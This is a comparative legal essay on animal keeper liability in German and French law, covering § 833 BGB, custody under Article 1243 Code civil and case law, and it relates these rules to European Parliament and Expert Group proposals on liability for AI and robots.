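# Animal keeper liability in German and French law and the European debate on AI liability

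## The German rule: strict liability for pets, presumed fault for working animals

Animal keeper liability is the part of tort law that determines who pays when an animal injures a person or damages property. An animal has no money and owes no duties, so European legal systems hold a person or an organisation liable for the harm. They differ on who is liable and on whether that party can avoid liability by showing that it took care. German law holds the keeper liable under § 833 of the Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch (BGB), the civil code in force since 1900. French law ties liability to custody of the animal. Both rules have drawn new interest since lawyers began to ask who should pay when a machine acting without step-by-step human control hurts someone.

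In 2011 the Oberlandesgericht Hamm, a regional appeal court, decided a case in which a woman stepped into a dog fight to protect her own dog, was bitten by the other dog, and sued its keeper. Under fault liability she would have had to prove that the other keeper acted intentionally or negligently, for instance by letting an aggressive dog off its lead. This is the normal position in German tort law, as teaching material from Universität Würzburg notes. Presumed fault reverses the burden of proof. The keeper is still liable only for carelessness, but has to prove that he or she was careful, and loses if the evidence is unclear. Under strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*), the keeper is liable even if he or she was careful, because a particular risk, here the dog, has led to harm.

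German law places the keeper of an ordinary pet dog under strict liability, so the keeper is liable even without fault. A court can still reduce the damages because of the victim's own conduct. The woman in Hamm recovered only half her damages because the court held her half responsible for her injury. The danger posed by the victim's own dog can also count against the victim. In BGH (2016), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, overturned an appeal court's refusal to make any deduction for the danger from the claimant's dog.

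### What the injured person has to show

The first of Section 833's two sentences contains the basic rule. Whoever keeps an animal must compensate the victim if the animal kills a person, injures a person's body or health, or damages a thing. *§ 833 BGB* (Bezzenberger, 2007), a one-page scheme for students, limits the protected interests to life and limb, ownership and other rights in things, so financial loss on its own is not covered.

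The harm must also come from an animal, of whatever species or size. Lawyers have argued about whether this includes bacteria and viruses, which spread and mutate beyond anyone's control. Mayrhofer (2023), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie*, a Munich dissertation on liability for people, animals and machines, would exclude them because nobody calls a virus an animal in ordinary speech, and because the laboratories that hold such organisms resemble genetic engineering firms more than people with horses or bees. She adds that § 833 sets no upper limit on damages, whereas the statute on genetic engineering does. This position reflects a general German principle that strict liability exists only where the legislature has ordered it for a listed risk. Under the prevailing view, courts may not extend it by analogy.

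Courts also require that animal danger caused the harm, although the wording of § 833 does not mention this condition. The BGH describes animal danger as unpredictable and independent behaviour in keeping with the animal's nature. Schippers, in *Tierhalterhaftung gem. § 833 BGB*, gives the usual examples of horses that shy, kick or bolt and dogs that jump up at people or bite them. BGH (2014) found no animal danger where none of the animal's own energy plays a part. § 833 therefore does not apply when an animal is flung about in a trailer during a road accident, or when one person throws a cat at another.

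Mayrhofer explains why such behaviour might deserve its own rule. She treats autonomy as independence from control by others, judged from outside, so she need not settle whether a dog has free will. Animals have this independence because they perceive their surroundings and draw conclusions from them, and because they learn from experience, so an animal may later respond differently to the same stimulus. She considers it doubtful whether animals can set their own purposes, and inborn rules seem to govern them more than they govern people, but nobody prescribes their individual movements.

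She also considers animals harder to predict than people. Keepers cannot question an animal, can hardly imagine what goes on inside it, and cannot assume that it respects legal or social norms. A keeper may know that a dog has a hunting instinct and has learned to obey, but not know whether it will hunt or obey on a particular walk. She gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that in about 1900 seemed to solve sums by tapping a hoof. Experts eventually found that it was reacting to tiny, involuntary changes in its questioners' faces and gestures.

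The BGH held in 1952 that no animal danger arises if the harm comes only from the animal's obedience, such as a horse's obedience to its rider. Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany* (2026), a briefing for conservation managers, applies the same idea to carriage horses that follow the coachman's instructions. The distinction can be narrow. Under a 1990 BGH judgment, the keeper is liable if burglars drive a horse out of its stable and it then runs on to the motorway of its own accord, but not if the burglars chase it on to the road.

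Mayrhofer finds this too narrow because a victim often cannot tell whether the animal was under control at the decisive moment, or who controlled it. The keeper can usually find out, and can then recover the money from the person at fault. She compares animals to cars, whose keepers are strictly liable even if the driver caused the harm on purpose, and escape liability only if someone used the car without their knowledge and consent. She would apply the same rule to animals. She would also exclude the thrown cat, but because it plays the same part as a thrown stone would. Her practical point is a good one. As the commentary on the Hamm case observes, a court can rarely establish whether a dog that bit on command did so purely on command.

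### The keeper and the guardian

Finally, the defendant must be the animal's keeper. Under the test that the BGH stated in 1988, the keeper is the person who has the power to make decisions about the animal, bears its costs in his or her own interest, and carries the economic risk of losing it. The owner is usually the keeper, but neither ownership nor physical possession is decisive. A court looks at who determines the animal's fate and care, who benefits from it, and who pays for its food and insurance. According to the Lifescape Project, an entry in an official animal register does not bind the court.

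The power to decide must be lasting, so a dog sitter is not a keeper. Companies and associations can be keepers, and one animal can have several keepers. A seven-year-old might also count as the keeper of a hamster, since strict liability does not depend on the capacity to be at fault. A keeper whose animal escapes remains its keeper, because the chance of escape is part of the danger. A finder replaces the original keeper only by taking the animal in permanently, in their own interest and at their own expense.

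Section 834 covers the animal guardian, who agrees by contract to supervise an animal without keeping it on his or her own account. The agreement can be informal or implied, but looking after the animal without one does not make someone a guardian. The law presumes that guardians are at fault, whether the animal is a pet or a farm animal, but they can always avoid liability by proving due care. The Lifescape Project gives the example of a landowner, the keeper, who buys and feeds a herd of bison while a rewilding association, the guardian, manages it. Both may be liable, in which case the victim can choose whom to sue and the two divide the damages between themselves.

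A keeper who hands an animal over therefore remains liable, and can be liable even to the guardian. In the 2014 case the claimant ran a boarding kennel and had taken in the defendant's dog for ten days. The BGH held that her role as guardian did not bar her claim against the keeper. It had decided similarly for a vet whom a horse kicked while he was taking its temperature. DGUV (2009), the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reported that treating an animal under a contract with its keeper is not acting at one's own risk, though a mistake by the vet can reduce the claim. The guardian's own duty can still cut the award sharply. In a 2017 riding case, which DGUV also reported, the Oberlandesgericht Nürnberg gave the injured rider's responsibility under § 834 the same weight as the other side's liability, so she bore half the loss.

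### The exception of 1908

In its first years, the code applied this rule to pets and working animals alike. The second sentence of § 833 now makes an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's occupation, business or subsistence. The keeper of such an animal is not liable if he or she proves either that he or she supervised it with the care the situation required or that the harm would have happened even with such care. The keeper's fault is therefore presumed. All other animals are classed as luxury animals, and their keepers remain strictly liable.

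The legislature added this sentence by a statute of 30 May 1908. Von Danwitz (2016), who wrote *Ungeklärte Fragen im Rahmen des § 833 BGB* as a law student, names the groups that pressed for it: the chambers of agriculture, the operators of hired carriages, and conservative politicians close to farming. They argued mainly that small farms often had no insurance for harm by animals and that a single award could ruin them. Speakers in the Reichstag wanted to protect people who had to keep animals out of economic need, above all the "little man". The national congress of German lawyers opposed the plan and recommended a different one under the jurist Enneccerus, but the legislature sided with the farmers.

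Courts set a high standard of care for this defence, and the standard rises with the danger of the animal and of the place. A horse that has kicked before needs closer supervision, and a paddock beside a busy road needs a better fence. An employer might supervise an employee less closely after years of good behaviour, but a keeper cannot do the same with an animal, since even a horse known to be gentle may do something dangerous in a new situation.

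Most disputes concern who may use the defence. The animal must be one that people in Germany regard as domestic. In one case, the keeper of a camel farm was leading two camels when barking dogs startled them. The camels ran forward and swerved, and a rider fell on her head. The Oberlandesgericht Stuttgart held in 2018 that camels may be domestic animals elsewhere but are not in Germany, where hardly anyone keeps them, so the keeper was strictly liable. Schippers reports that he would have lost even with the defence, because one person leading two nervous camels has too little control over either.

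The animal must also serve an economic purpose. If it has two uses, the courts consider the main purpose its keeper has given it, not what it was doing at the time of the accident. A horse kept mainly for hire is therefore still a working animal when its keeper rides it for pleasure. In BGH's *Tierhalterhaftung* (2017), two horses broke out of a paddock and a minibus hit one of them on the road. The court limited the defence to keepers with a genuine economic purpose and, as DGUV's *Zu den Anforderungen an die Exkulpation nach § 833 S. 2 BGB* (2017) records, sent the case back to the appeal court.

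The BGH (2010) refused the working-animal defence to a charitable association after a woman fell from one of its horses. The association did not seek a profit and used its horses for the purposes in its statutes. *Keine Entlastung nach § 833 S.2 BGB* (juraexamen.info) explains that the defence failed because a keeper's activity must be mainly economic. Yet in 1972 the BGH had accepted a police dog as a working animal, although it conceded that the state has no "occupation" in the proper sense. The two decisions are hard to reconcile on the statute's wording alone.

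### Does the privilege still convince?

Von Danwitz argues that the main reason for sentence 2 disappeared when the insurance gap of 1908 closed. If people who keep animals for companionship are liable without fault, he sees even more reason to hold people who make money from animals to the same standard. In his example, a riding stable's horse and a privately owned horse each kick a passer-by and cause the same injury, but only the stable can avoid liability by proving that it took care. The victim's claim therefore depends on how the animal is normally used, which the victim did not know and which did not affect the injury.

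Von Danwitz also criticises the requirement that the animal be domestic. Courts still use a definition from the Reichsgericht, the highest court of the old empire, which covers tame species that people breed and keep for use under the keeper's control. A farmer's bull meets this definition but a trained circus elephant does not, though both can do serious harm. Ostrich farming is established in Germany, but ostrich farmers cannot use a defence that is open to horse breeders. Von Danwitz thinks these differences may breach the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment.

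His two complaints conflict, however, because the privilege seems too wide in the case of the riding stable and too narrow in the case of the ostrich farm. He considers a modern definition of the domestic animal that would include every species people now keep, but this would extend fault liability, and he believes that keepers should in principle be strictly liable. A consistent solution would need new legislation to narrow sentence 2.

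In 2009, as DGUV reports, the BGH accepted that insurance against harm by animals is now common but upheld the distinction between pets and working animals. It found the distinction still not wholly unjustified, because keepers of working animals depend on them for their livelihood. That reason is enough to uphold the statute, but it is a weak argument for adopting such a rule.

Mayrhofer offers a better reason than insurance. She argues that strict liability requires a special danger and a person with a special relation to it. The danger must be one that care cannot fully control, which is true of every animal. That alone is not enough, because many ordinary activities would then carry strict liability. The risk must also stand out from the normal risks of daily life, for example by being especially great. She puts non-domestic animals in this class. Domestic animals respond better to training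 and supervision, so the danger that remains after all due care is considerable but not especially great.

She therefore adds a further ground for domestic animals: the danger of a luxury animal is "unnecessary", meaning that the public gains nothing from it. Strict liability makes an activity more expensive and may discourage it too much, but society loses little if fewer people keep animals that benefit only their keepers. It also seems fair that the keeper should pay, since the victims had no share in the advantages. Working animals, by contrast, bring the public cheaper and more varied goods, and sometimes more safety, as when a guard dog protects better than a watchman would. Strict liability also requires a considerable danger, because if uselessness alone were enough, private cyclists and skiers would be subject to it too.

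The keeper has a special relation to this danger because he or she can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, or at least insure against it, and also enjoys the benefits of the animal. Mayrhofer uses the same reasoning to limit claims against the keeper. Someone who mounts another person's horse takes control of it for his or her own benefit, and should as a rule bear the risk that it bolts. The courts are more favourable to riders. In LG Koblenz (2022), a woman with forty years' experience had an accident on a horse she had ridden before, and the judges held that she had taken no unusual risk.

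Mayrhofer defends presumed fault for working animals as a middle course. She argues that the keeper knows far better than the victim how he or she supervised the animal. A wrong judgment also does less harm if it goes against the keeper, who profits from the animal and, in a business, can pass the cost on to customers. She considers it an open question whether a given accident probably involved carelessness, because the standard of care is high but animals remain unpredictable even when a keeper meets it.

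If public benefit is what matters, a charity's therapy horse deserves the privilege at least as much as a riding school's horse, so Mayrhofer rejects the decision about Ronny. She proposes that the legislature extend sentence 2 to all animals kept in the public interest, perhaps using the list of charitable purposes in tax law as a guide. Her theory is only a partial answer to von Danwitz's passer-by, because one of the public benefits she counts is a wider choice of leisure activities, and someone who never rides gains very little from horses for hire.

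She nevertheless prefers the division to a single rule for all animals. Strict liability for every keeper, as in the Draft Common Frame of Reference (an academic model code for European private law), might discourage useful activities whose remaining risk is modest. Insurance does not remove this objection, because stricter liability raises premiums. Presumed fault for every keeper, as in Switzerland, would be too lenient towards people who keep wild animals or who expose others to considerable danger for their own pleasure.

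A general clause would instead have judges decide in each case whether the animal was especially dangerous. English and American law partly do this by imposing strict liability for dangerous species and for individual animals whose dangerous tendencies the keeper knew. Mayrhofer doubts that courts could do it well. A judge can seldom tell whether a bite was a peaceful dog's single lapse or a sign of its character, and experts can give only limited help, especially with bees. If the dog has bitten before, its keeper already has to take greater care, and ordinary fault liability will usually apply. Keepers also could not know in advance which rule applied to them. She does see a case for general clauses where new risks appear faster than a legislature can list them, as with technology, but the dangers of dogs and horses have long been familiar.

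## The French rule: liability follows custody

French law has a single rule for all animals. Under Article 1243 of the Code civil, an animal's owner, or anyone using it for as long as that use lasts, is liable for the damage it causes, whether it was in that person's custody or had strayed or escaped. The wording has not changed since the original edition of 1804, which Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) reproduces. Légifrance's *Code civil* dates the present numbering to 1 October 2016, and older judgments cite the article as 1385.

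### From presumed fault to liability without fault

The article does not mention fault, but the courts at first justified liability under it by presuming that the owner had been careless. In *Montagnier v. Leydon* (1885), a mule knocked flints off the top of a wall, and the falling flints injured Montagnier. The appeal court dismissed his claim because Leydon, the mule's owner, had not been negligent. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, quashed that judgment. It still spoke of a "presumption of fault", but held that only an accidental event (*cas fortuit*) or the victim's own fault could rebut the presumption.

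Proof of care therefore did not help the owner. The court kept the language of fault, but the liability has in substance been strict since then and is taught that way today. Delebecque explains in *La responsabilité du fait des bâtiments ou du fait des animaux* that it arises automatically and does not rest on fault. A driver who collides with a dog, for example, need not prove that anyone looked after the dog badly.

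The main defence still open is force majeure, an external event that the defendant could neither foresee nor resist. It removes liability altogether. A third party's act has the same effect only if it meets the same conditions. Otherwise the defendant must pay the victim in full and can then claim a contribution from the third party. The victim's own fault usually only reduces the damages. In one case, a tethered dog bit a man whom its owner had invited to inspect its fangs. The appeal court awarded full damages, but the Cour de cassation, in a ruling reprinted in *Analyse de decision de justice*, objected that the appeal court had not considered whether the man's fault had contributed.

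### How custody passes from owner to user

The modern definition of custody (*garde*) comes from a 1941 decision of the Cour de cassation. A thief had taken a car belonging to a Dr Franck and run a man over. The court held that Franck no longer had custody of the car because he had lost the use, direction and control of it. Université d'Orléans' *La responsabilité du fait des choses* defines direction as the power to decide what a thing is for, such as using a ladder to pick fruit, and control as the power to decide how someone uses it. Merely handling a thing does not give someone custody of it.

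The courts apply the same test to animals. They treat the "user" in article 1243 as the person who has direction and control of the animal, and they presume that this is the owner. To avoid liability, the owner must prove that custody had passed to someone else. Custody passed, for instance, when an owner entrusted a horse to a jockey who also trained it, but not when a farmer paid to graze cows in another farmer's meadow.

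Custody is in principle indivisible, so either the owner or the user is liable, not both. If the user has taken custody, the victim has a claim under article 1243 only against the user. Several people can share custody if they have the same power over a thing, as spouses do over a lawnmower they own together. But French law has no equivalent of the German rule that the keeper remains liable alongside the guardian. This difference also matters when the user is the one injured. The German kennel owner who was hurt by a dog she was boarding could sue its keeper. If a French court found that custody had passed to her under the boarding contract, she would have no such claim, because she would be the person liable for the dog.

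In practice, custody passes less often than the definition suggests. Denizot (2026), in *La responsabilidad del propietario por el hecho de sus cosas*, argues that the courts quote the Franck test but usually hold the owner liable anyway. In a 2020 case, an eleven-year-old visiting his mother's friends found an air pistol in their cellar and injured himself with it. The owners were upstairs and knew nothing about it, yet the Cour de cassation held that they still had custody. In principle, the boy's age does not explain the decision, since the same court held in *Gabillet v. Noye* (1984) that a young child had custody of the stick with which he put out a friend's eye. The reason, according to Delebecque in *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, is that the owners could have secured the pistol or locked the room. That is a sensible reason to blame them, but it has little to do with who directed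 and controlled the pistol.

Denizot agrees with the results but thinks the test is wrong. She points out that article 1243 makes the owner of a strayed animal liable even though the owner has lost control of it, which is the opposite of what the court decided about Franck's car. The conflict may be smaller than she suggests. A thief had taken control of the car, but nobody has taken control of a runaway dog, so if the owner is not liable, nobody pays. Still, the court's reason in 1941 was that Franck could no longer supervise his car, and the owner of a runaway dog cannot supervise it either.

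Denizot also argues that owners should be liable because they introduce a source of accidents for their own benefit and are the obvious people to insure against it. She quotes Geneviève Viney, a leading writer on French tort law, who wanted custody always to lie with the owner because this would prevent many disputes. Denizot also criticises the courts for transferring custody more readily to professionals. In her view, they assume that a trainer's skill gives real power over a horse, when the accident often shows that nobody could have controlled it. Their approach also reintroduces fault, because the trainer seems to be held liable for doing the job badly.

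### What "caused by the animal" means

An animal can cause harm without touching anyone. The Cour de cassation decided such a case on 17 January 2019 (no. 17-28.861). Two experienced riders had turned into a dead-end lane with their horses at a walk. After about twenty metres, two large dogs that had been playing on a bank above the lane suddenly ran towards them. The dogs came no closer than ten metres and showed no aggression, but the first horse bolted, and the second rider, Audrey E., fell. Nobody saw her fall, and she could not remember it.

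The first judge found that the dogs had played no active part in the accident. The appeal court in Lyon disagreed. It reasoned that the dogs must have frightened either her horse or the first horse, which then frightened hers, and that the accident started with the dogs in both cases. The court added that article 1243 does not require an animal to behave abnormally, and it awarded her about €821,000. Each dog's owner was liable for the whole sum, including the owner whose dog had run out to join the other.

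The owners then argued that, without contact, the victim must show that the animal's position or behaviour was abnormal, and that these dogs had done nothing unusual. The Cour de cassation rejected their appeals without adopting the Lyon court's view of the law. It set aside the remark about abnormality as unnecessary, because the facts already amounted to abnormal behaviour. The dogs were big and off the lead, and they ran down from a bank that the riders could not see, which made the surprise worse.

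The ruling suggests that abnormality is still necessary when there is no contact, although the court did not lay this down as a rule. It also suggests that the test is fairly easy to meet. Running about and playing is normal for dogs, so the court must have judged the situation from the riders' side. A court deciding whether the owners had been careless would also consider the lead and the hidden bank, so the line between strict liability and fault is less clear here than in theory. A German court would start from animal danger, so the argument that the dogs had only behaved like dogs would help the victim.

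The case would have been simpler if a dog had run into her horse. According to the Université d'Orléans, courts presume that a thing played an active role if it was moving and hit the victim. Otherwise, the victim has to prove that it did. In a 2012 case, a shopper who tripped over a low white wall in a car park lost because the wall was in good condition, clearly visible and in a normal place.

### From animals to all things

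The 1804 code had special rules for only two kinds of thing, animals and collapsing buildings. The Université d'Orléans explains that animals were dangerous because of their autonomy, and buildings because of poor maintenance. The first paragraph of what is now article 1242 also mentioned liability for things in one's custody, but lawyers long read it as just an introduction to those two rules.

Industrial accidents changed this. In the Teffaine case of 1896, a faulty weld caused a steam engine to explode on a towboat, killing a mechanic. Vergès (2014) explains in *Risks and Uncertainties of Scientific Innovations in French Liability Law* that nobody could prove a person had been at fault. The Cour de cassation therefore turned the forgotten paragraph into a rule of its own. In the Jand'heur case of 1930, which arose from a road accident, it confirmed that custodians can escape liability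 only by proving force majeure or another external cause for which they are not responsible. The courts also refused to limit the rule to dangerous things or to things that move without a human hand, so it now covers floors and stairs as well as machines.

A custodian of a thing is thus in much the same position as Leydon was with his mule. Delebecque sees no technical difference between liability for things and liability for animals, although claims about animals still fall under article 1243. The courts took the idea of custody for the general rule from the old provisions and, as the Université d'Orléans observes, left out the awkward words about strayed and escaped animals. Parliament has since removed large areas from the general rule, including most traffic accidents in 1985 and defective products in 1998.

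Manufactured things also raised a problem that animals do not. Someone who buys a gas cylinder decides where it stands and who handles it, but has no influence over its internal condition. If it explodes and injures the buyer, the buyer is the presumed custodian and has nobody to sue under article 1242. The courts responded by dividing custody in two. The manufacturer kept custody of the structure (how the thing was made), even after selling it. The owner or user had custody of its behaviour (how it was used) and was liable for, say, throwing the cylinder at somebody.

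The Cour de cassation introduced the distinction in 1956, in a case about exploding oxygen cylinders, and applied it to a bottle of fizzy water in 1975. It remained an exception for products with their own energy and a hidden defect, such as televisions that imploded. In 2003 the court refused to extend it to cigarettes. By then, according to the Université d'Orléans, the distinction had already lost its purpose. The EU Court of Justice had ruled in April 2002 that victims could not choose between the European rules on product liability and a general national rule covering the same ground. Delebecque still teaches the distinction as part of the law of custody, but claims against manufacturers for defects now normally fall under product liability.

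### The French and German rules compared

French law differs most visibly from German law in not separating luxury animals from working animals. In von Danwitz's example of the stable's horse and the private horse, both victims could claim under French law without proving fault, and neither owner could avoid liability by proving care. A farmer with a well-fenced herd is likewise in the same position as someone who keeps a dog for company.

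For keepers of working animals, the French defences are therefore much narrower than the German ones. For pet owners the difference is small, and French law may even be more lenient, since force majeure frees a French owner from liability, while Delebecque describes the German pet keeper as unable to escape it. The two systems also treat victims differently. A German court might have reduced Audrey E.'s award because her own horse also posed a danger, whereas the French court awarded full damages because she had done nothing wrong.

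France has a general rule of liability for things, article 1242, which a court can apply to a new kind of machine at once. In Germany, the machine falls under fault liability unless an existing statute already covers it or the legislature acts.

The French approach is expensive for people who work with dangerous animals. In October 2023, Taché de la Pagerie, Auzanot and other deputies introduced a bill, *Proposition de loi visant à protéger les acteurs des fêtes traditionnelles*, to protect the bull festivals of southern France, where breeders and organisers run bulls through the streets or let the public into a ring with them. The deputies complained that breeders and organisers are liable for accidents even if they have done nothing wrong. They reported that insurance premiums had risen sharply and that insurers were gradually withdrawing, but gave no figures.

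The deputies blamed the courts for no longer accepting the defence that the victim had knowingly taken a risk. The Cour de cassation abandoned that defence for things in 2010. Delebecque's notes on animals still list it as a ground for reducing damages, but the Lyon court in the dog case shared the deputies' view that it is no longer accepted, except in special situations such as sports competitions. The bill would have added a paragraph to article 1243 making the owner liable only for fault if the victim had deliberately run the risk and either the animal was wild or the victim knew it was dangerous. Joining in a festival or failing to keep a reasonable distance would have counted as running the risk.

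Like the German reform of 1908, the bill followed complaints about insurance, but its exception is narrower. The German exception depends on why the keeper has the animal and applies to every victim, whereas the French one would have depended on what the victim chose to do, so an uninvolved passer-by would have kept the full claim. The Senate had already adopted a similar text, but article 1243 was still unchanged when Denizot quoted it in July 2026.

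### Tangible things only?

Article 1242 refers to "things" without saying whether they must be physical. The government's planned reform of civil liability would settle this. The draft of April 2016, translated into English by Dejean de La Batie (2016) in *Proposals Reforming French Civil Liability*, limits this liability to "tangible things". It also codifies the case law, defining the custodian by use, control and direction, presuming that the owner has custody, and requiring proof of a defect or abnormality where a moving thing has not touched the victim. A final sentence extends these rules to animals, which would have ended their separate rule after more than two centuries.

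A later version, reproduced in Lexing (2017), still limits the rule to tangible things (*choses corporelles*) but drops the sentence about animals. Neither version has become law. Knetsch (2022) observed that the reform seemed to have been put "on the back burner", partly because the government had chosen to pass it through parliament, which takes longer than issuing an ordinance. If the limit were adopted, the custody rule would still cover a robot that ran into a pedestrian, but probably not a program that caused harm through its output alone.

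## From keeper to operator in the EU texts

Tort law in the European Union is mostly national. The main exception is product liability, which a 1985 directive harmonised. So when members of the European Parliament began to discuss robots, they had no European rule on keepers or custodians to extend. Parliament cannot propose legislation itself. It can only ask the Commission to do so, which it did in 2017 and 2020. Between the two requests, a group of experts advised the Commission in a report. None of these three texts has legal force.

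### How animals dropped out of the 2017 resolution

The first request began with a draft for Parliament's legal affairs committee, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016). Delvaux asked whether the law should regard autonomous robots as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or create a new category for them. Her question concerned the robots' legal status, and she did not propose applying the rules on animal keepers to robot owners.

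Several members then tried to remove animals from the list. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), the official collection of proposed changes, contains three amendments that would have done so. Two would have left only legal persons and objects, while the third, by Marietje Schaake and Matthijs van Miltenburg, would have kept natural persons as well. Gilles Lebreton wanted to delete the whole passage. None of these members gave a reason. Two others reworded the passage but kept animals in it.

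The final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), has no such list. It raises only the question of whether robots fit the existing legal categories or need a new one, and it does not mention animals.

Parliament's description of the problem is nevertheless close to animal law. It defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control, which is almost how Mayrhofer defines the autonomy of animals. It also expected robots to learn from their own experience and behave unforeseeably, so that a victim might find nobody who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. German courts describe the danger posed by animals in similar terms. But Parliament drew no conclusions about keepers from these similarities.

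Delvaux had wanted strict liability "as a rule", so that the victim would have to prove only the damage and its causal link to the robot's harmful behaviour. The European Parliament asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach". Under the latter, the person liable is the one who can minimise the risk and deal with its effects, whether or not that person was negligent.

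Strict liability and risk management may not be alternatives. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), a study that Andrea Bertolini wrote for the legal affairs committee, presents risk management as a form of strict liability, imposed on the party best able to control and manage the risk. On that reading, strict liability means that fault is not required, and risk management determines who pays. The keeper of a pet dog would often be liable under both.

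Parliament's remarks on training are further from keeper liability. Parliament said a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's ability to learn and the length of its training. Delvaux had suggested that a robot's autonomy should reduce everyone else's responsibility, and that only a long "education" should increase that of its "teacher". A German keeper is liable whether a dog is well or badly trained. French custody depends on power over the animal, not on how long anyone has trained it. Parliament also warned against confusing the skills a robot gets from training with those it learns by itself, but did not explain how a court could tell them apart.

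Parliament modelled its insurance proposal on car insurance. It suggested requiring producers or owners of certain robots to insure them, with a fund for uninsured damage and a public register linking each robot to its fund. Motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance would take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. Parliament said that a human must be responsible for the time being, but it also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, liable for the damage they cause.

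### What the experts said about animals

The idea of electronic persons proved very controversial, and the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the Commission appointed in 2018, rejected it. The group's report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), points out that a liable machine needs money, which somebody has to provide. If a self-driving car had too little, its victims would try to sue the person who benefits from it. If it had enough, making it a legal person would be a formality.

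The experts mention animals in a short history of strict liability. From the 19th century onwards, legislators introduced strict liability for new risks such as trains, cars and power lines. Even before that, tort law often helped victims by shifting the burden of proving fault to a defendant who controlled a particular source of harm, such as an animal or a defective building. The experts add in a footnote that some European countries hold the keeper strictly liable, others presume fault, and some distinguish between types of animal. They were illustrating an old technique, not offering it as a model for machines. In another footnote they call the French liability for things a "peculiar solution", because it is not limited to any specific object or risk.

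The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies took the comparison with human helpers more seriously. If a business is liable for an employee who injures someone, it should arguably also be liable for a machine that does the same job. The group found this argument "quite convincing" and recommended applying the same rules to both. It also noted that the argument could draw support from Roman law, which treated slaves as property and made their owners answer for them.

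The comparison with human helpers is difficult to apply because national rules on liability for helpers vary widely. In Germany, for example, an employer can avoid liability by proving that it selected and supervised the employee carefully. Where an employer is liable only for an employee's misconduct, a court also needs a standard for judging the machine. The experts proposed applying the standard for human helpers until machines outperform people, and then judging the machine against comparable technology that the operator could be expected to use.

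### The operator

The group's main proposal on strict liability is in findings 9 to 12 of its report. Finding 9 recommends strict liability for technologies that may typically cause significant harm, such as those operated in non-private environments. Whether harm is significant depends on how often it may occur and how severe it may be. The experts based their recommendation on equal treatment: if a machine is about as dangerous as something already subject to strict liability, its victims should have the same protection. They did not think that novelty alone justified strict liability.

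For the time being, the proposed strict liability rule was meant mainly for machines that move in public spaces, such as vehicles, drones, and delivery or cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed. It would usually not cover smart home appliances. Surgical and industrial robots in confined spaces would usually be excluded too, since patients have contractual claims and factory workers have compensation schemes. But if a factory robot's sensors failed and it ran into a passer-by on the street, the passer-by should be able to claim from the factory without proving fault.

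The experts' proposal is much narrower than keeper liability. § 833 has no threshold of size or severity, and it applies at home as well as in the street. German law also distinguishes between animals kept for a living and those kept for pleasure, but the experts made no such distinction for an owner's use of a machine.

Finding 10 places strict liability on the operator, meaning the person who controls the risk of the operation and benefits from it. The experts had discussed at length whether the producer should be liable instead of the owner, user or keeper. They noted, in favour of producer liability, that technical failure would replace human error as the main cause of accidents, and that the producer can prevent such failures most cheaply. On the other hand, the keeper still decides when, where and why to use the machine, and benefits directly. Producers who were strictly liable for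 the operation would in any case pass the cost of insurance on to owners through the price.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found the terms "owner", "user" and "keeper" unhelpful for new technologies and chose "operator" as more neutral and flexible. Control can range from switching a machine on to setting its destination or next task. The more autonomous the machine, the less anyone controls the details, and the company that updates its software may then have more influence than the person who starts it.

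Finding 11 therefore distinguishes two operators. The frontend operator primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. For example, a private owner who decides to go shopping in a self-driving car is the frontend operator. The company that updates the car's maps and software and decides when it needs maintenance is the backend operator. The company also benefits, for instance from the data the car generates.

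Strict liability would fall on whichever operator has more control over the risk. The experts did not want to compare the operators' benefits, which are often hard to quantify. In Finding 12, they add that legislators may have to reconsider existing defences. For example, some national traffic laws require a driver or excuse an unavoidable event, and neither rule suits driverless vehicles well.

### How close is the operator to the keeper?

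The experts rejected the word "keeper", but their definition of the operator closely resembles the German test for an animal's keeper. The operator's control corresponds to the keeper's power to decide about the animal, and the operator's benefit corresponds to keeping the animal in one's own interest.

Unlike a keeper, however, an operator need not pay for the machine's upkeep or bear the risk of losing it. A keeper's power must also be lasting, whereas the experts counted merely activating a machine as a form of control. Animal law also has no counterpart to the backend operator, since a breeder cannot suddenly alter a dog's behaviour after selling it. The nearest precedent is the manufacturer's custody of a product's structure in French law, but that manufacturer did nothing more to the product after the sale, while a backend operator keeps changing the machine.

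The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies more likely modelled the operator on the keeper of a car than on the keeper of an animal. German road traffic law also makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable, so the operator's resemblance to an animal keeper does not show that the group borrowed from animal law. Most of the group's examples concern vehicles, and it noted that Germany had deliberately left the rule on vehicle keepers unchanged when it adapted its law to automated vehicles.

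A practical weakness of finding 11 is that the victim has to know who had more control. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot may be able to find out who sent it, but is unlikely to learn how much influence a software provider had over its route. The experts saw this problem and said that legislators should ideally specify which operator is liable for each technology. For cars that can drive without human help, they suggested the provider who runs the system and enters the car in the national register.

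In his study of July 2020, Bertolini argues, by contrast, that each technology should have its own rules. He would therefore look for the party best able to manage a particular risk instead of applying one general concept. This would make the law more predictable for victims, but legislators would have to keep up with every new kind of machine.

### From "a car or pet" to a car

Animals also appear in the draft of Parliament's second request, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020). Voss observed that many national laws impose strict liability for risks that the defendant has created for the public, such as cars, or "cannot control, like animals". He then argued that the "deployer", his word for the frontend operator, should be liable because this person controls a risk, "comparable to an owner of a car or pet".

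The two remarks are compatible, despite their apparent contradiction, if controlling a risk differs from controlling behaviour. In the first, the owner of an animal cannot control it, while in the second the owner is liable because they control a risk. A dog's keeper cannot determine what it does at every moment but decides whether to keep a dog, where to take it and whether to let it off the lead. The same is true of someone who sends a delivery robot into a crowded street.

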